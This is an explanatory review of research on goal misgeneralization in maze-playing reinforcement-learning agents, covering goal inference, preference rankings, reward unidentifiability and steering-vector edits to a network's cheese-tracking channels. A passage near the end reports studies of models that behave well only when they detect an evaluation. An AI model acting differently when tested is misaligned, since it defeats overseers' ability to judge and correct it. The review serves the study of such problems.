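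If a path reaches the goal wherever the goal is, the test also correctly assigns a high probability that an agent produced it. This is why the definition of goal misgeneralization also requires a low test reward.

Once a path looks goal-directed, the same ingredients show which goal best explains it:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The probability of a goal given the path is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of the path under that goal. Suppose a mouse takes the best step towards its goal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random, which gives each wrong direction a probability of about 3.3%. Every step before the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, is equally probable under both goals and cancels out. One step past the fork towards the corner is 27 times as probable if the mouse's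 goal is the corner than if it is the cheese, and two steps are 27² = 729 times as probable.

The prior over goals can delay the conclusion. If the researcher initially considered cheese a thousand times as plausible as the corner, cheese would still be slightly ahead after two steps, and the corner would lead by about 20 to 1 after three. But a goal that isn't on the list has a prior of zero, so no number of steps can make it plausible.

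Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose a prior and compute the sums in rich environments, and that some systems, such as groups of interacting agents, don't fit the division into agents and devices. A more realistic way to get p_agt(τ | R) would be to train a network on each candidate goal R and record the paths it takes, but they consider this intractable too. Their game-playing networks each took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor. At that rate, training one network for each of 400 candidate squares would take 12,000 hours.

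The method has another weakness when an agent has more than one goal. The sum over R represents the researcher's uncertainty about which single goal the agent has, so it doesn't describe a mouse that sometimes wants cheese and sometimes the corner. Each of its paths would look goal-directed, but some would point to the cheese and others to the corner. A researcher who pooled a hundred runs and looked for the single best explanation might conclude that the mouse wanted cheese and made many mistakes.

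### A mouse that wants cheese in some mazes

Mini and colleagues studied a mouse of this kind, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

The remaining failures could have been random, or something about the maze could have determined them. To find out, the team used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a maze and turns the total into a probability. They fitted it to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this ten times with different splits. Three distances were enough to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy:

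- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The formula made about 18 mistakes per hundred mazes instead of 29. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unavoidable, because the mouse draws each move at random from its network's probabilities.

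The team had begun with 11 features, six of which beat the 71.4% baseline on their own. These six were strongly correlated, since cheese that is many steps away usually looks far away too, and correlated features can produce misleading weights. The team therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and with 200 random subsets of the six features. Only the weights on the three distances listed above kept the same sign every time. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of the weights, and rely on their sign and stability instead.

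The effect of straight-line distance is the surprising one. Two mazes can both have the cheese 12 steps from the decision square but at different straight-line distances. In one, the route doubles back and the cheese is just behind a wall, two squares away. In the other, the route is straight and the cheese is 12 squares away. An agent that cared only about discounted reward would treat these the same, because the cheese is the same number of steps away. The regression suggests that this mouse is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall, although it sees the whole maze in every picture and could spot the cheese equally well in both.

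The team concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it, and that the mouse has several goals that depend on context. Mini and colleagues report in an earlier write-up that Alexander Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project started. He was guided by shard theory, the view that training gives an agent several drives, each active in particular situations. His early proposal makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards.

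The evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese affects the mouse's choice is still fairly thin. Leaving that distance out of the regression lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and leaving out the number of steps lowers it to 81.9%. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the top-right square lowers it to 75.9%, so the choice depends mostly on how far the cheese is from that corner, where it used to be. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps influences the mouse, but more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square. Their confidence rests partly on a pair of mazes in which a longer route made the mouse far less likely to pursue the cheese while both straight-line distances stayed the same.

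They also repeated the regression for 13 networks whose training regions ranged from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares, using about 550 mazes for each. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the top-right square each had an effect in the same direction in all 13 networks. A greater straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese made cheese-seeking less likely in nine networks, had no effect in three and made it slightly more likely in one.

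Limited ability could also explain part of the result. A network that can't trace a winding route accurately might use straight-line distance as a rough substitute for the number of steps. It would still be trading off the cheese against the corner in the ordinary way, but with an inaccurate measure of distance. The regression also predicts whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. A mouse that turned towards the cheese and got lost counts the same as one that chose the corner, and a mouse has more chances to get lost on a longer route. In some mazes the mouse reached neither place. Recording both the turn and the final destination would help separate these cases.

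The team's earlier analysis shows another way such regressions can be hard to interpret. They fitted the formula on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000, predicting the outcome with 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%. One of its four features was the distance from the decision square to the top-right corner. The team expected the mouse to be less interested in cheese when the decision square was far from the corner, but the formula gave the opposite result. On its own, the feature had the expected effect, yet removing it from the formula made the predictions noticeably worse. The team said this confused them, and the later paper leaves the feature out.

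Some runs are hard to explain with any of these distances. In one maze, the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the top-right corner. Behaviour like this led the team to look inside the network for separate goals.

### Ranking 24 objects

Mini and colleagues had to explain a choice between two destinations. Brown and Young measured preferences among many more and asked how those preferences depend on everything an agent has been trained to do. Their mazes are 8 × 8 squares. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step.

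Twelve of their agents each learned to reach a single object, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The researchers then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a different red or black object. This gave 96 more agents, each with two stages of training. In another 190 agents, at least one stage included a second object that gave no reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

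To turn the results of the two-object tests into a ranking, Brown and Young used Elo scores, a system developed for chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent goes to A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An option with a 200-point lead over another is preferred 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91% of the time. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A must beat C about 91% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one maze agent with such a cycle of preferences among cyan, yellow and purple lines, but the margins were so small that they attributed it to chance.

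Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were 89.73% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes pairs for which the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, because predicting a near-tie means little.

The ranking also includes an entry for reaching neither object, with its score set to zero. An agent usually leaves an object alone if its score is negative, and on average these agents had negative scores for most objects. This helps to separate indifference from inability. If an agent reliably reaches its training object but goes past a blue ring and a green circle, it can evidently navigate and probably isn't pursuing either of them.

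A consistent ranking doesn't show that an agent has a set of values, because an agent that approached whatever looked most like its training target would also produce a consistent ranking. The scores are also averages over 100 runs in different mazes, so they can't show whether distance affects the choice, as it seems to for Mini and colleagues' mouse. Two objects would get roughly equal scores whether the agent always took the nearer one or chose between them at random.

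### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young found that when an agent is trained on two goals in succession, the earlier goal persists. They measured preference for a feature, such as being blue, by averaging the scores of all objects that share it. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. The same happened across their two-stage agents, whether or not the two goals had a feature in common. A list of candidate goals for a decorrelation test should therefore include the goals of earlier training stages.

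When two goals share a feature, training on the first changes what the agent learns from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red during the second stage, and it ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

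They explain these results with a small model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history, which they call latent policy gradients. The model describes an agent by ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ lists which features the object has, and S is a table, shared by all agents, of how readily each feature is learned and how much it spills over onto others. An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). To simulate a stage of training, the model adjusts w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term controlled by a constant τ keeps that probability from climbing to 100%, so the goal's value settles at 1/τ. If the simulation runs until it settles, the new w is

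w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Training therefore raises the goal's value to the agent from its current level to 1/τ, and divides the increase among the goal's features.

A simplified example reproduces all the effects above. Suppose every feature starts at zero, all are equally easy to learn with no spillover, and 1/τ is 1.4, close to the value Brown and Young fitted. Training on a red diamond raises the values of red and diamonds to 0.7 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it is already worth 0.7 because it is red, so it needs only another 0.7 to reach 1.4, and red and crosses gain 0.35 each.

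| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

When the goal changes from a red diamond to a red cross, the diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross gains only half as much as it would have without the first stage. Reversing the stages swaps the values of the diamond and the cross. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started from zero, and the order would have made no difference.

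Brown and Young scored the full model by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. It scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version using only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. A version without the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order can change the preferences of particular agents, but it explains little of the variation overall.

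The model has 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted these only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance (0.185 against 0.378, where lower is better). This is encouraging for predicting an agent's goals before testing it. But all the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, and the model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features.

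### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

After training on a yellow line, Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to go by colour. Brown and Young's agents went by shape more than colour on average. Brown and Young point to earlier research showing that convolutional networks, a standard type for processing images, tend to classify things by shape. This can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' network was convolutional too.

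The size of the objects is one likely reason. Langosco and colleagues' agent often saw its line as a few pixels or not at all. Brown and Young drew every object in a 16 × 16 pixel square and didn't shrink the picture, so their agents had much more information about shape to learn from.

The choice of shapes also matters. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses drove preferences with a strength of 8.9, plus signs and rings with 6.1 each, and diamonds with only 3.5. Blue (4.8) and red (4.5) were both stronger than diamonds, but black (1.6) pulled down the average for colours. Individual agents also differed by shape. One trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues tested only one shape, a thin diagonal line, against one colour, and that line may be as weak a shape as the diamond.

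The background colour could also affect what an agent can distinguish. On black, an agent that relies on the green colour channel can't see a red line. On white, red and blue objects both show up as dark patches in that channel, so the agent couldn't tell a red cross from a blue one and would appear to prefer shape. The open squares in Brown and Young's mazes are lighter than the black walls, which might have made their agents appear to prefer shape too.

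The networks also differed in depth, with 15 convolutional layers in Langosco and colleagues' and three in Brown and Young's. The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences mattered. A more direct test would be to train Brown and Young's network on a yellow line, drawn large enough for it to detect, and then give it a choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

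## What behavioural tests cannot determine

Better tests could settle some, but not all, of the open questions about these maze agents. Two different goals can produce the same behaviour in every environment a researcher tries, and an agent's behaviour also depends on what it expects to happen and how well it plans.

### Goals that produce the same behaviour

A decorrelation test is an informal version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why more than one reward function may fit the same behaviour.

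Representational unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. Suppose four squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an agent. Subtracting 1 from each value and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with these values would make the same choices. This ambiguity is harmless because the two functions express the same goal in different units.

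Adding a constant to the reward at every step, or subtracting one, is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long the run lasts. In the Procgen maze, reaching the cheese ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.999, a bonus of 1 at every step of an endless run would be worth 1,000, so a mouse that got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese would do better to avoid it.

No test can strictly exclude an agent that values every square equally, because any behaviour is optimal for it, including running to the corner every time. Amin and Singh set this possibility aside. That seems reasonable, since it would be a strange coincidence if an indifferent mouse chose the corner a hundred times in a row.

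Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any tried so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and prefer shortest paths that pass through y. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

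Langosco and colleagues describe a similar problem in goal misgeneralization. More training mazes with the cheese in the corner won't show whether the agent's goal is to reach the cheese or the corner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) likewise concludes that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well.

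### When experiments can identify a goal

Amin and Singh prove that chosen experiments can eliminate experimental unidentifiability, but they need strong assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally for one fixed reward function, which isn't constant.
- The function assigns a value to each of a fixed set of states, such as the squares of a grid.
- The experimenter can make any action lead from any state to any other, with any probability.
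- The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, not just along the paths it happens to take.

The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so seven are enough to find the best of 100 states, and another seven find the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent between staying and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state, its current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By adjusting the odds for all the states at once, the experimenter can find every value to within 0.01 in seven more experiments.

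That makes about 21 experiments for 100 states, and only about 35 for 10,000. The assumptions are therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of possible goals. For example, the experimenter must be able to make a step to the left carry a mouse to the opposite corner.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many attempts to infer these values from a single maze was off by more than 5 on some square. When the experimenter chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

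The simulated agent planned perfectly, but trained networks don't. Amin and Singh's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that chooses its moves partly at random, like the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied.

### Wanting the corner or expecting cheese there

A mouse that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere may want to be in the corner, or it may want the cheese and wrongly expect to find it there. In the second case, it has the intended goal but a false belief.

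One could watch what the mouse does when it finds the corner empty. If it searches the rest of the maze, its goal is probably the cheese. If it stays, it could still have either goal. Langosco and colleagues' networks have no memory of earlier steps, so a mouse whose goal was the cheese might leave the empty corner and go straight back.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They were writing about inferring what humans want, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

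p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, and false beliefs can be among the causes of those mistakes. An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A run to the corner therefore has many explanations:

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
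|---|---|
| The corner | Well |
| Cheese | Well, but it wrongly expects the cheese to be in the corner |
| To stay away from the corner | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | It runs to the corner whatever its goal |

Testing an agent in more environments doesn't necessarily show which proxy it pursues. If a planner and a reward function together explain everything the agent does, then so do the opposite reward function and a planner that treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards.

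Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation in which the agent wants nothing is barely longer than a description of the policy itself, and no exact explanation can be much shorter than that. They also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than this one, but their reasons concern the irregularity of human biases and may not apply to a maze agent.

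To infer what an agent wants, we need an assumption that doesn't come from its behaviour or from a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. When we calculated earlier that one step past the fork made the corner 27 times as probable as the cheese, we assumed that the mouse usually steps towards what it wants. If we assumed that it usually steps away from what it wants, the same step would favour the cheese. The first assumption is far more sensible, but our justification for it doesn't come from watching the mouse.

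Economists often make similar assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes methods that infer people's preferences by assuming that they choose rationally given their beliefs. In one application, researchers used Danish car owners' choices under a high tax on new cars to infer their preferences, then predicted what they would do under lower taxes, which Denmark had hardly ever tried. Such predictions can be very useful, but they depend on the assumption of rationality as well as on the data.

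*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward. A researcher could study agents trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, whose goal is less in doubt, to see what navigation mistakes they make. This would help only if the corner mouse makes the same kinds of mistake.

Knowing an agent's beliefs would make its goal easier to infer, and vice versa. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals on request, an experimenter can work out from its policy what it expects each action to lead to. But their method requires the experimenter to know which goal the agent is pursuing. An experimenter who has only the policy knows neither the goal nor the beliefs. Editing a network's activations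 can leave the same ambiguity, since an edit that redirects the mouse may have changed where it expects the cheese to be rather than its goal.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Uncertainty about beliefs can make an agent unpredictable even when its goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They call the agent grounded if its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. An outside intervention then shifts the environment by setting a variable Z to a fixed value z. An observer who has seen the agent's decisions and their results in training tries to predict what it will do after this shift.

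The preference gap between two decisions is the utility the agent expects from one minus the utility it expects from the other. The observer can rule out a decision d* if some alternative d has a higher expected utility in every internal model that fits the observations. With utility Y scaled from 0 to 1, and no other information about the case at hand, this is possible exactly when

P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) · E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

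Here P_d(z) is the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z when the agent chose d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The shift doesn't affect these cases. The agent's expectations about the other cases are unknown, so the left side sets their utility under d to 0, and the right side sets their utility under d* to 1. The observer can rule out d* only if d still has the higher expected utility.

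Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients of five equally common types. The second column shows whether a patient's blood pressure is already at the level a second drug will later produce.

| Patient type | Already at the new level? | Treatment 0 works? | Treatment 1 works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
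| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. If every patient also takes the second drug, nothing changes for types 1 and 4. Treatment 1 still works for both types, which make up 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 still works for only one of them, which makes up 20%. For the other three types, the AI could expect either treatment to work for all, some or none of them.

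The AI may therefore expect treatment 1 to work for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since the gap could be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so an AI with that model would switch to treatment 0.

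No set of results could have ruled out either treatment here. If a share p of the training cases already had the new value of Z, whichever decision the agent made, the left side of the condition is at most p and the right side is at least 1 − p. The condition can therefore hold only if p is more than one half, and here it is 0.4. If 90% of patients were instead already at the new level under either treatment, the observer might be able to rule one out. For example, if 80% of all patients were at that level and recovered under treatment 1, and the same figure under treatment 0 was 50%, the worst case for treatment 1 would be 80% and the best case for treatment 0 would be 60%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

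So far we have assumed that the AI pursues the same measure of health that the observer records. If it has learned a proxy instead, the range gets wider. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI whose proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy. The preference gap can then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the observer cannot use the training data to predict what the AI will do. The same is true if the AI learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how they changed.

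These ranges allow for every internal model that fits the data, including some a doctor would find absurd. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing the causes involved, or observing an agent grounded in several environments, can narrow the ranges.

### Choosing and interpreting tests

If the assumptions about planning stay fixed, each new test can only remove candidate goals. It therefore makes sense to choose the next maze based on which of the remaining goals it would distinguish, as Amin and Singh's best method did, and to report all the goals that still fit the agent's behaviour.

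Predictions are most reliable in conditions close to those tested. A mouse that has reached the cheese in hundreds of varied mazes will probably reach it in another maze of the same sort. Those successes are much weaker evidence about a maze with two pieces of cheese, which might confuse the mouse as two white lines confused Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agent.

An agent may also behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if an agent can respond to signs of being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that does so only when tested. To show that such an agent is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when its input clearly indicated an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the input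 only implied one. This is a practical concern for larger models too, since *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

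## Finding and editing goal representations in the maze network

Looking inside an agent can help answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. Mini and colleagues studied the network controlling the mouse that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. They found activations that track the cheese's location, swapped them between mazes to see whether the mouse's choices changed, and then edited them to send the mouse elsewhere. The edits worked often enough to show that the activations affect where the mouse goes. Whether they are part of the mouse's goal is less clear, because they could simply record where the cheese is.

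### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found channels in the network's first layer that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that respond specially to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and watched how each of the 128 channels about halfway through the network changed. In 11 channels, the high activations visibly moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive activations where the cheese is and negative ones elsewhere. When the team set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less interested in cheese, and its behaviour seemed otherwise unchanged. A small effect makes sense if the other ten channels carry much the same information.

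To test whether the mouse uses these channels, the team patched all 11 with their values from another maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse.

Across 200 mazes, patching in a different cheese location changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the location was the same. The patch may still have worked in some of the other 60%, because the route to the new location may begin with the same move, or the mouse may prefer the corner wherever the cheese is.

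The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information, and a second measurement supports this. In 30 mazes, the team measured how much patching changed the mouse's action probabilities, averaged over every open square, and repeated this with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
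| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the team expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, patching those channels has 70% of the effect it has with the cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues report that Turner found these results weaker than expected. They suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves in general. The averages also include many corridor squares where the mouse has only one sensible move, which would make all four numbers small.

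### Redirecting the mouse with one number

The team next set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 by hand, left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged, and let the network finish its calculation. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation's position. This targeting is approximate because the channel's 16 × 16 grid covers a maze of up to 25 × 25 squares.

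To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues define the normalized path probability. Suppose the shortest route from the mouse's starting square s₀ to a target square sₜ takes t steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move aᵢ at square sᵢ. Then

P_path(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse reaches the target without a wrong move. It shrinks as the route gets longer, even if the mouse is equally reliable at every step. A mouse that makes the correct move 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing a 10-step route perfectly and a 4% chance of completing a 30-step one. Taking the t-th root gives 0.9 in both cases, so near and far targets can be compared.

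The team removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. In 13 × 13 mazes, the normalized path probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. This difference compounds over a route. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a 20-step route perfectly about once in 6,000 attempts, compared with once in 1,400 at 0.695.

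Neither figure is a success rate, since a mouse that hesitates or steps back can still reach its destination. A team member roughly estimated that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time, and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

The edits work less well for squares far from the path between the mouse's start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse rarely goes to those squares either, so the team also divided the probability of reaching each square with the edit by the probability without it. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edits helped even where they seldom succeeded.

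Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. This is plausible, but the edits may also have been weaker because a single large number poorly imitates what real cheese does to the same 11 channels. One could test this by copying in those channels' activations from a maze with cheese on the target square. If real cheese still attracted the mouse more strongly than the copied activations did, the rest of its influence would have to come through other channels.

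### Subtracting cheese and adding the corner

Other edits change all 32,768 activations at once. One is the team's cheese vector, a steering vector computed by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. The mouse is at its starting square in both cases.

Subtracting this vector while the mouse is at the starting square must have the same effect as removing the cheese, because it gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. But the team subtracted the same vector at every step, and the activations change as the mouse moves, so the method was not guaranteed to keep working. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

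Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change little because the network already detects the cheese there. If so, a cheese vector should work in another maze only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that the vector usually transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position and did nothing when the cheese was far away. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector had a different effect from removing the cheese, so the explanation is incomplete.

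The method also worked on nearly all of the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions. The exceptions were the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and the one trained on a 2 × 2 region, where the result was ambiguous. Turner had predicted, with 80% confidence, that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of the 14.

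Turner also built a top-right vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when a passage led all the way to the corner of the picture, so Turner added such a passage to a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the new ones. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix agrees with Turner's account.) Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner, including in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

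Subtracting the top-right vector does not make the mouse avoid the top-right corner. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one, but adding 20 times the vector made the mouse much more likely to go down or left. Vectors from one maze often work in another, but a vector from a small maze attracted the mouse to the middle of a larger one. That could happen if the vector marks a position in the image, since the game pads small mazes to fill the same grid.

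Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But the two mazes used to build the vector have different walls, so it may instead make the network respond as if there were a passage to the corner.

### Looking for the choice between cheese and corner

The cheese-tracking channels are halfway through the network, so the choice between cheese and corner could happen later. A subsequent analysis of the same network looked for this choice in the last convolutional layer. It began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first move towards the cheese from up to right. In these mazes and rotated copies, channel 121's activations added up to at least 35 when the first move towards the cheese was up, and to less than 11 otherwise.

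When the cheese is in the region used for training, a total above 30 almost always means that the cheese is up, and the mouse goes up and gets it. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time if the total is above 30, but usually towards the corner instead. Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right towards the cheese 33% of the time and right towards the corner 65% of the time.

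Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52% across 1,000 mazes. The mouse newly succeeded in 157 mazes and newly failed in 35.

There is a simpler explanation for this result than a repair of the goal misgeneralization. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it needs to go up less often than usual to reach the bottom right. Any edit that makes it less inclined to go up should help, even if the channel has nothing to do with the choice between goals. A good control would repeat the edit with cheese in the top-left corner. If the mouse did worse there, channel 121 would seem to control upward movement, with the choice of where to go made earlier.

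### A desire for cheese or a belief about it

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their first write-up objected that the channel may only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. If so, moving the high activation would be like moving the cheese in the picture.

The two explanations match on the most striking edits but differ on some of the others. In the table below, "an edit to a desire" means one that changes where the mouse is trying to go or how much it wants cheese.

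| Edit | If it changes a belief | If it changes a desire | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a high activation elsewhere in channel 55 | The mouse goes there | The mouse goes there | It often did |
| Subtract the cheese vector | It ignores the cheese | It ignores the cheese | It mostly did |
| Add the cheese vector | Little changes, since it already detects the cheese | It seeks cheese more | Nothing changed |
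| Subtract a cheese vector from a maze with the cheese far away | Nothing changes | It ignores the cheese | Nothing changed |
| Patch in cheese-tracking channels from a maze with cheese far from the corner | It usually ignores that place, as it does real cheese there | It goes to that place | It usually went to the corner |

The last three results favour the belief interpretation. None is conclusive, because a desire could already be at full strength or could depend on location. Still, if the cheese vector represented a general desire for cheese, it should be possible to use it to reduce that desire wherever the cheese was, and the vector doesn't have that effect.

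Mini and colleagues replied that the distinction matters less than it seems. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese, so changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is would count as changing part of that motivation. They also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations on their own. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so the channels aren't interchangeable. The team think each channel may start a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

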